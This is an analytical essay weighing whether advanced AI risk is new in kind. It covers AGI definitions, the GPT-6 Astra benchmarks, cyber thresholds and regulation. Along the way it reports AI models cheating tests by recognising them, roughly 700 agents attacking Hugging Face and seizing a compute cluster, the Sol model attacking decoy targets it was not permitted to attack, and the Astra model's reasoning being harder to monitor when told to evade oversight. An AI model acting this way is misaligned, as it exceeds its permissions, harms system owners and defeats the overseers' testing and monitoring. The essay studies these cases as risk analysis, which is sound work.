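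Before a safeguard has ever stopped it, an AI agent can read a description of the safeguard and plan around it, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to do. Bacteria can't plan around a hospital's prescribing policy, but burglars and hackers can read about locks and firewalls, and security engineers have long assumed that they do. So adaptation with foresight isn't new either, although until recently only human attackers were capable of it.

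An agent may also start inside the system it endangers, with passwords its owner gave it. The closest precedent is a dishonest employee, and companies limit what such a person can do by restricting access and keeping records. These measures become harder to apply when thousands of agents work faster than anyone can read the records.

Defenders can use AI as well. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that look for flaws in software by feeding it unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long worked on a scale that people can't match, and anyone can download them, yet they ended up helping defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems. But when malicious software first began to spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and a 15-year-old could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk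 from AI unless governments invest in protecting them.

### Good behaviour under test

Epic's sepsis tool did worse in hospitals than in testing because its developers had tested it with information that wouldn't be available in time. A better test would have revealed the problem. A system that could recognise tests and behaved well only during them would be much harder to detect.

Suppose a system does something dangerous in 1 of every 100 situations of a certain kind. If it can't recognise tests, the chance that it passes all 500 tests of such situations is about 0.7 per cent, so a clean record is strong evidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. If it recognises 98 per cent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the chance of a clean record rises to about 90 per cent, so the same record is very weak evidence.

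Volkswagen's diesel scandal is a precedent for a product cheating a test, but not for one doing so without its makers' knowledge. In 2015, American regulators revealed that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose, so some people knew exactly what it did. An AI model might learn to cheat tests during training without anyone intending it, for instance if its trainers penalise bad behaviour only when they can see it.

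In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. They argue that if the robot stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so a system that took commands too literally would never reach a position of real responsibility. This works against a clumsy system, but not against one that behaves well until it is trusted, just as a clerk who intends to steal a fortune will handle small sums honestly for years. Employers therefore also require two signatures on large payments and carry out surprise audits, which work whatever the clerk's intentions are.

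Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls of this kind for AI. They also point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, which an employer cannot do with a clerk. They acknowledge that how useful this is depends partly on how much people invest in learning to interpret those workings.

### Many copies, one flaw

If 100 hospitals each use an AI system with a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day, and the systems fail independently, an average of one system fails each day and neighbouring hospitals can take the patients. Ten or more systems would fail together on only about one day in 13 million. If every hospital uses a copy of the same model, and all the copies fail for the same reason, the average is still one failure a day. But all 100 systems then fail together on one day in 100, with no failures on the other 99, and when they fail no neighbouring hospital can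 take the patients.

Computer worms had already shown the danger of a shared flaw in the 2000s, when most computers ran Microsoft Windows and a program that exploited one flaw could spread through a huge number of them. The flaw was in the computers under attack, and the worm did only what its author had written. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, might both share a flaw and do the damage themselves, dividing the work among them as about 700 agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

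Copies can also stop together. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that most of the agents in that attack, including the ones coordinating it, stopped at about the same time on 12 July, for unknown reasons. A developer can also repair every copy at once if they all run on its own servers, but not if people have already downloaded the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the worms to argue against restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because many different models would be less likely to fail together. But having more developers also makes it more likely that one will make a serious mistake. If each developer has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a disastrous model, the chance that at least one of ten does so is nearly 10 per cent. Having many different models therefore protects people best when no single model could do irreparable damage.

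### No second attempt

The reply to Rao that discusses trading systems also argues that people improve most technologies by releasing them, watching them fail and fixing them, but that a misaligned AI might be in use almost everywhere before anyone noticed the problem. The damage could then be too great to recover from.

Suppose each new version of a product has a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure. If people survive each failure, they should expect about one failure over ten versions and a chance to learn from it. If every failure is final, the chance of getting through all ten versions is about 35 per cent.

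Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent, because nobody can fight one nuclear war to learn how to prevent the next. The reply accepts that they may be an exception to the usual pattern, in which people learn from failures and fix what caused them. Advanced AI would then not be the first hazard of this kind, but the precedent is not reassuring, because governments have had to rely on treaties, inspections and sometimes military force to contain nuclear weapons.

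Small AI failures may come before large ones, as the incidents of July 2026 suggest. They help prevent later disasters only if they share causes with them and people notice them in time. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack only after other agents, in a separate evaluation, found keys that the attackers had left behind and used them to take over one of the company's computing clusters. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked the last attackers out.

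Whether an AI failure could be final depends on how much power a system could gain, which is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

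The comparison supports doing more research, but it doesn't show that people can wait. Someone who has to act before the results arrive, and who thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 4 per cent, faces a risk of 2 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject these numbers for AI because no similar past events or precise models support them. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to confident claims that the risk is tiny.

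### Profit from the dangerous ability

Advanced AI differs from hazards such as earthquakes because companies make money by improving it, and some of the improvements that customers pay for are also dangerous. A model that is better at finding flaws in software is worth more both to a bank that wants to repair them and to a thief who wants to exploit them. This feature isn't new, since dynamite was useful to both miners and terrorists for the same reason.

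Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can fix the incentives, as it did with steamboats. One way is to make companies liable for the damage they cause, but this works poorly when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion sells a product with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would therefore expect to lose money by buying a $500 million safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected damage.

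The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute acknowledges that a careless company's eventual failure is little consolation if the company might take civilisation down with it. Rules that apply before a release, such as safety standards for aircraft, don't depend on the company surviving to pay for the damage. But regulators then have to know what to test for, and the results could be misleading if a model recognised the tests.

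### The case without the term "general intelligence"

A computer worm can spread through millions of machines without having anything like general intelligence. The case for unusual danger may not need the concept either, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that theirs doesn't. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), they write that the answer could be yes or no, depending on what the question means. They usually avoid the term "artificial general intelligence", and say that their argument rests on simple claims like these:

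1. At some point, AI will probably have whatever lets humans, and not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities.
2. At some point, AI will surpass humans.
3. Powerful AIs will probably pursue goals stubbornly, because doing so is useful for many tasks.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right about ChatGPT, since the danger from a future system doesn't depend on what we call a present one. But their first claim reintroduces general intelligence by describing it without naming it. They also call the missing ingredient a "spark of generality" and include it in their definition of smarter-than-human AI.

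Using a description in place of a theory can be harmless. Doctors could talk about "whatever causes cholera" before anyone had identified the bacterium. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that what sets humans apart may be a combination of abilities rather than a single property, but they assume that a machine could acquire it. Early humans had much the same brains as people today and built no rockets, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to knowledge and tools. If factories and universities are part of what lets humans build rockets, an AI would need access to them too. Defenders can answer that an AI would start with humanity's written knowledge and might be able to get the rest by hiring people or hacking systems, which may be true but adds a step to the argument.

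The second claim again requires choosing weights for different abilities, since Yudkowsky and Soares define superhuman AI as clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans. Their definition of superintelligence avoids this, because it describes a system that humans can't compete with in any practically important field. But then much of what they need to prove is already in the definition, and they have to show separately that such a system is coming.

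The third claim includes a reason to expect agency, rather than assuming it without argument. That reason better supports persistence within a task than goals that outlast the task.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare their position to seeing a truck speeding towards you, when you don't need a theory of its engine to know you are in danger. That is true, but you can see the truck's speed and direction. The equivalent for AI would be measurements of particular abilities, such as how often a model can break into a well-defended network. A judgement that AI is getting smarter is much less precise.

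An argument built on such measurements wouldn't need the concept of general intelligence. Its premises could be that companies will build systems that can break into most networks, and will run many copies of these systems and connect them to important services; that some of the systems will ignore limits to finish their tasks; and that people will sometimes notice too late. Researchers can test or monitor each part of this argument, but it supports only the conclusion that AI could cause serious disasters. To conclude that AI could kill everyone, its defenders would have to describe a route to extinction and the abilities it requires, or rely on the idea of a system that beats people at everything. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI could cause extinction without being superintelligent. If so, it should be possible to specify which abilities would be enough.

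### New in kind or a new combination

A hazard is new in kind if it has a dangerous feature no earlier hazard had. It is a new combination if all its features are familiar but haven't occurred together before. The entries below are rough judgements, and the last row describes AI as people worried about it expect it to be.

| Hazard | Responds to defences | Can behave better in tests | Many copies fail together | Could be final | Sellers profit from more power |
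|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant bacteria | Yes, by natural selection | No | No | No | No |
| Computer worms | Through their authors | Sometimes | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Trading systems | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Not so far | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | No | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Advanced AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

Each of the five features has a precedent, so the case that advanced AI risk is new in kind is weak. The closest to an exception is a product that learns to cheat tests without its makers intending or knowing it. The case that the combination is new is much stronger, and the combination matters because the usual remedy for one feature often depends on the absence of another. Regulators could respond to the Flash Crash with circuit breakers because the market recovered. Inspectors can rely on tests of an aircraft wing because the wing behaves the same whether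 or not it is being tested. A hospital with a flaw can rely on neighbouring hospitals if they don't share it. An AI system with all five features would weaken these remedies at the same time, although nobody has yet shown that any system has all five to a catastrophic degree.

Whether AI is normal doesn't settle how strictly to control it, though the policy debate often proceeds as if it did. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) treats AI's normality as the fundamental question. As Kapoor and Narayanan report, he argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and that this difference from earlier technologies justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell. But governments also use extraordinary measures to contain nuclear weapons, which Rao lists among ordinary risks. And although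 the PocketOS deletion involved a fairly new kind of software, an ordinary precaution, giving the software a more limited key, would have prevented it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to extraordinary restrictions doesn't depend on AI being normal either. They argue that nuclear controls work partly because weapons need enriched uranium, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. If they are right, restrictions would be hard to enforce even if the danger were unprecedented. But a delay of a few months could be worthwhile even against a familiar danger if it gave hospitals time to repair their software.

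They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before any harm has appeared, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Restricting developers to prevent misuse meets the second criterion, because a criminal does the damage. The criterion fits the Hugging Face attack badly, because there was no criminal and the agents belonged to the developer. By their definition, requiring OpenAI to prove that it can contain its agents before it runs them again would be a fairly ordinary policy, because it would burden the company responsible after harm had already happened.

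Stronger measures, such as halting the training of more capable models, need stronger justification. Their advocates have to show that specific weaker measures would fail, for example because the models can recognise when they are being tested or because a failure would spread before anyone could stop it. They don't have to prove that AI is unlike anything before it. Only the view that existing safety engineering has nothing to offer depends on AI being new in kind, and the Hugging Face attack counts against that view if known methods would have prevented it.

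## Other framings and what each one misses

A regulator who wants to restrict a model has to say what makes it dangerous, and general intelligence is only one possible answer. Analysts could instead look at the model's particular abilities, AI's effects on society, how people use the model, or the companies that build and sell it.

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, argues that asking when AGI will arrive distracts from the more useful question of what AI systems will be able to do. A system could become very powerful in some fields while staying far below human level in others, so it could be dangerous without ever seeming to qualify as AGI. Sotala doubts the arguments that AGI is close, but thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that there is little danger in the near future. Suppose a hospital's managers expect AGI in 2040 and plan to replace their old computers before then. They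 would be unprepared for a model in 2027 that could break into those computers but do little else.

People can use the term AGI and still study particular abilities. But a single date for AGI is easier to plan around than a list of abilities, and the hospital's managers may never ask for the list.

### Four replacements

| Framing | Unit of analysis | What an analyst measures | Risks the analyst can find early | Risks the analyst may overlook |
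|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | One ability of one model | Success at tasks such as breaking into a defended network | Dangerous abilities, before release | Abilities not on the list, and harm from models below the threshold |
| Transformative AI | Society as a whole | Economic growth, employment, the pace of research | Broad changes such as mass unemployment | Sudden disasters that begin with one system |
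| Applications | One use, such as reading X-rays | Errors in that use, and who suffers from them | Faults in familiar products | What the same model can do outside that use |
| Institutions | Companies, their owners and regulators | Ownership, incentives, liability, dependence on suppliers | Careless deployment and concentrated power | Unexpected abilities of a particular model |

A capability threshold is the level of a specific dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards. To set one, a developer chooses a harm, such as an attack on a power grid, works out which abilities that harm would require, and decides in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards. The analyst who compared systems A and B did the first part by looking at their two software scores and ignoring the average.

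In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a change might show up in economic growth. A world economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, while one that grows by 30 per cent doubles in less than three.

The definition of transformative AI doesn't mention minds, so a thousand narrow programs could together qualify. Analysts who use it are also encouraged to consider changes that no test of a single model would reveal, such as one country pulling far ahead of the rest. But nobody can measure a model's effect on history before its release, and growth figures arrive late. The definition could also miss a disaster in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills millions of people, because this could happen without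 AI ever having sped up the economy.

Mueller would rather regulate particular applications, using the laws and expertise that already exist in each field. Medical regulators would oversee medical AI, for example, and copyright law would cover copying books for training. This approach suits faults in a single product, like those of Epic's sepsis tool, and avoids arguments about what intelligence is.

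Assessing risk by application works less well when one model has many uses. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's demonstrations and claims for its latest model included formatting a contract, laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return. A tax authority could check the tax return, but would have no reason to ask whether the same model could break into a web browser. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before anyone had given them an application.

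Institutional questions are about the people around the model. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 papers on existential risk and found that almost none discussed the economic and political conditions that AI depends on. They propose asking whether an argument deals with ownership, infrastructure and regulation, and whether the people making it would gain from drawing attention to AI. One exception compares uncontrollable AI to the corporate market, which already manipulates people to earn a return on capital. Such papers may be rare in the review partly because it covered two databases, and the reviewers acknowledge that critical researchers seem to publish elsewhere.

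An analyst using this framing could have warned PocketOS that it depended on one cloud host for both its data and its backups. But the analyst would struggle to predict which of two models from the same company was more likely to misuse a key, because both models would have the same owners, investors and legal duties. Someone would have to test the models to find out.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI

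On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model in those demonstrations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Information Age reports that Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring AGI would have no significance.

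Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which players have to work out both the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference comes from the harness, the software that controls what a model remembers and which tools it can use. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

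| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Its best run in the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

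The Provider Adapter harness may be the fairer comparison with people, because the human players could remember why they had made their earlier moves. At the maximum setting in that harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because every model gets the same interface.

As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, OpenAI's launch table compared scores from different harnesses. It set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. OpenAI already knew how much the harness mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about the effect of keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations. When both models use the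 Standard harness, the improvement is still enormous, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

Neither of Astra's scores could show that it was AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, so Astra's 62.7 per cent counts against it. But ARC Prize said at the test's launch that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever be enough. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that nobody has a definition of AGI stable enough to test against.

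Risk analysts have reason to care more about the higher score, whatever it shows about AGI. Criminals can use the features in the Provider Adapter just as developers can, and they will choose whichever set-up works best.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra could break into well-defended systems

OpenAI had been asking a narrower question about Astra for a month. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety rules, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

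- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI could act while still unsure because its rules already specified precautions to take when it suspected a model had reached this level.

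The later tests gave more reason for concern. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39 per cent on this test and Sol 5.5 per cent. TNW notes that OpenAI later changed Sol's figure to 11.5 per cent and was then considering changing it back, but Astra was far ahead either way. In expert assessments, Astra also combined unknown flaws in a well-defended browser into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

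OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and let only a group of testers use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. The version for ordinary customers reviews and repairs code but refuses to write sample attacks that prove a flaw is real. OpenAI could choose these limits without deciding whether Astra was AGI.

Whether a system counted as AGI once had commercial consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes an agreement under which Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies needed a definition they could apply. In 2023 they reportedly settled on systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, a test that was easier to apply because it measured money instead of intelligence. Under terms Microsoft (2025) announced in October, an independent expert panel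 would have had to verify any declaration of AGI.

The Decoder reports that a new agreement removed the clause, and Willison dates the removal to April 2026. If the clause had survived until September, the panel might have had to rule on Astra using evidence that ARC Prize itself considered insufficient. The panel's ruling would have affected Microsoft's rights, but it wouldn't have shown which of Astra's abilities to restrict.

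### What the Critical rating left out

Answering the narrower question still required judgement. OpenAI wrote the conditions, ran most of the tests and decided what counted as "many" systems or a "hardened" one. It also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a variant of Astra for security professionals, as Critical. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, that model could not defeat fully locked-down targets and solved none of the 15 hardest challenges in one set. The rating may well be right, because a model can be very dangerous without beating every defence, but another company could interpret the same wording differently.

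Restrictions can also burden defenders. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can download other companies' models and remove the safeguards.

The threshold also did nothing to prevent the most serious known incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and it took no part in the attack (Fortune, 2026), so the two models that did were below that level. An analyst who looked only for Critical abilities would have missed both.

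A rating based on ability also doesn't show what a model tends to do. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol some of the hardest tasks from the ExploitGym test, along with decoy targets that they had no permission to attack. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. These were OpenAI's own tests, based on an incident it already knew about. When OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring, it also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. Even so, the result shows why developers need to measure a model's behaviour separately from its ability.

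### Dangerous abilities that nobody listed

The best argument for keeping the idea of generality is that a broadly capable system can acquire dangerous abilities that nobody thought to list. Astra, for example, can book a tennis court, and it also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on a previous limit of 240. No developer could write a test for every ability that a model with such a wide range might have.

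Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 dangerous abilities and a developer tests for five of them. If a broad model has a 2 per cent chance of acquiring each ability independently, it has about a 10 per cent chance of acquiring at least one of the five tested abilities and about a 26 per cent chance of acquiring at least one of the other 15. A narrow model that could acquire only one of the 20 would have a 2 per cent chance of becoming dangerous in any of these ways. If abilities instead tend to improve together, high scores on the five tests would give some warning about the other 15.

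Abilities can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a developer adds safeguards when a model reaches 80 out of 100 in hacking or in persuasion. A model that scored 70 in both would trigger neither, yet it might persuade an employee to reveal a password and then use it to do damage that its hacking alone couldn't achieve. Testing combinations soon takes a lot of work, since 20 abilities make 190 pairs.

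Persuasion is an example of an ability that a real list left out. OpenAI's original 2023 framework had a category for it, but the company dropped the category in 2025. The following year, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could out-persuade debate champions. This shows that a list depends on its authors' judgement about which abilities will matter, even when they already know about the ability they leave out.

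This argument supports a modest use of generality. Developers have a reason to search more widely when a model can do many different things, but they can't use the argument to predict what they will find. It also isn't evidence that a broad model will have goals or be powerful in every field.

The European Union's AI Act uses breadth in a similar way, defining a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't require the model to have goals or act independently, whereas OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones also have to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training took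 more than 10^25 calculations. When deciding whether to add other models to the group, officials can consider how autonomous they are.

The Act's history is also evidence against relying on applications alone. The European Commission's 2021 proposal was fairly close to Mueller's approach, because it sorted AI systems by their intended use and set stricter rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Lawmakers added the general-purpose category during the negotiations, as models that could do all these things and many others became important. The final law covers both applications and general-purpose models.

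A voluntary code of practice for developers lists four risks: attacks using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who follow it must also look for other risks, so it deals with unlisted abilities better than a fixed list would. A developer following the code would have to consider persuasion even if its own framework had no such category. But developers may still miss risks that the code doesn't list.

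Breadth is a poor guide to some dangers. A model trained only on genetic sequences might help someone design a virus, but it probably wouldn't count as general-purpose. Defining general-purpose models by their breadth also brings back the problem of deciding what counts as a separate task. The Commission's guidelines largely avoid this problem by classifying models by how much computing power went into training and whether they can generate language, images or video. These criteria are easier to check, but they measure breadth only indirectly.

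### Whether the AGI framing distracts from present harms

Some critics think talk of AGI does harm by distracting from problems AI already causes. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, describe it as a cover for abandoning the social contract. They cite former Google head Eric Schmidt, who said people needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* calls AGI an "apocalyptic decoy" and says regulators should instead ask who is liable when criminals clone a relative's voice to steal money.

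Schmidt's remark and the proposed ban are better evidence about hopes for AGI than about fears of it. The ban would have blocked state laws on catastrophic risks as well as those on fraud and discrimination, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The episode may show that excitement about AGI can weaken regulation of every kind, but it doesn't show that people who worry about extinction stop worrying about fraud.

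Bareis and colleagues claim more generally that attention is limited, so resources spent on one possible future must come from another or from a present problem. This is true when the budget is fixed. A regulator with ten investigators who assigns four of them to catastrophic risks has six left for everything else. But warnings about catastrophe might persuade a government to hire ten more. Bareis and colleagues don't measure which happens.

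SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable for harm. Critics said that such proposals steered the debate towards speculative threats. But the bill would also have placed legal duties on large technology companies, whose power is one of these critics' concerns. Because it was aimed at disasters, it would not have helped someone who was refused a loan by a biased program.

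Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants remained much more worried about the immediate harms.

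Research on other risks suggests that people can pay less attention to a risk without worrying less about it. "Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses" (2023), by Matthew Sisco and colleagues, found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, attention to climate change fell as attention to the disease rose, but people who became more worried about the disease didn't become less worried about the climate. Something similar could happen with AI. Newspapers might print fewer stories about biased hiring software in a week when everyone was discussing extinction, even if their readers cared about biased hiring as much as before.

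Neither study looked at how governments spend their money or time, which is Bareis and colleagues' main concern. Researchers could compare how regulators allocated staff and how funders allocated grants before and after the 2023 extinction warnings. If spending on catastrophic risks rose while spending on fraud and discrimination fell, they would still have to check whether one caused the other, since a change of government could explain both.
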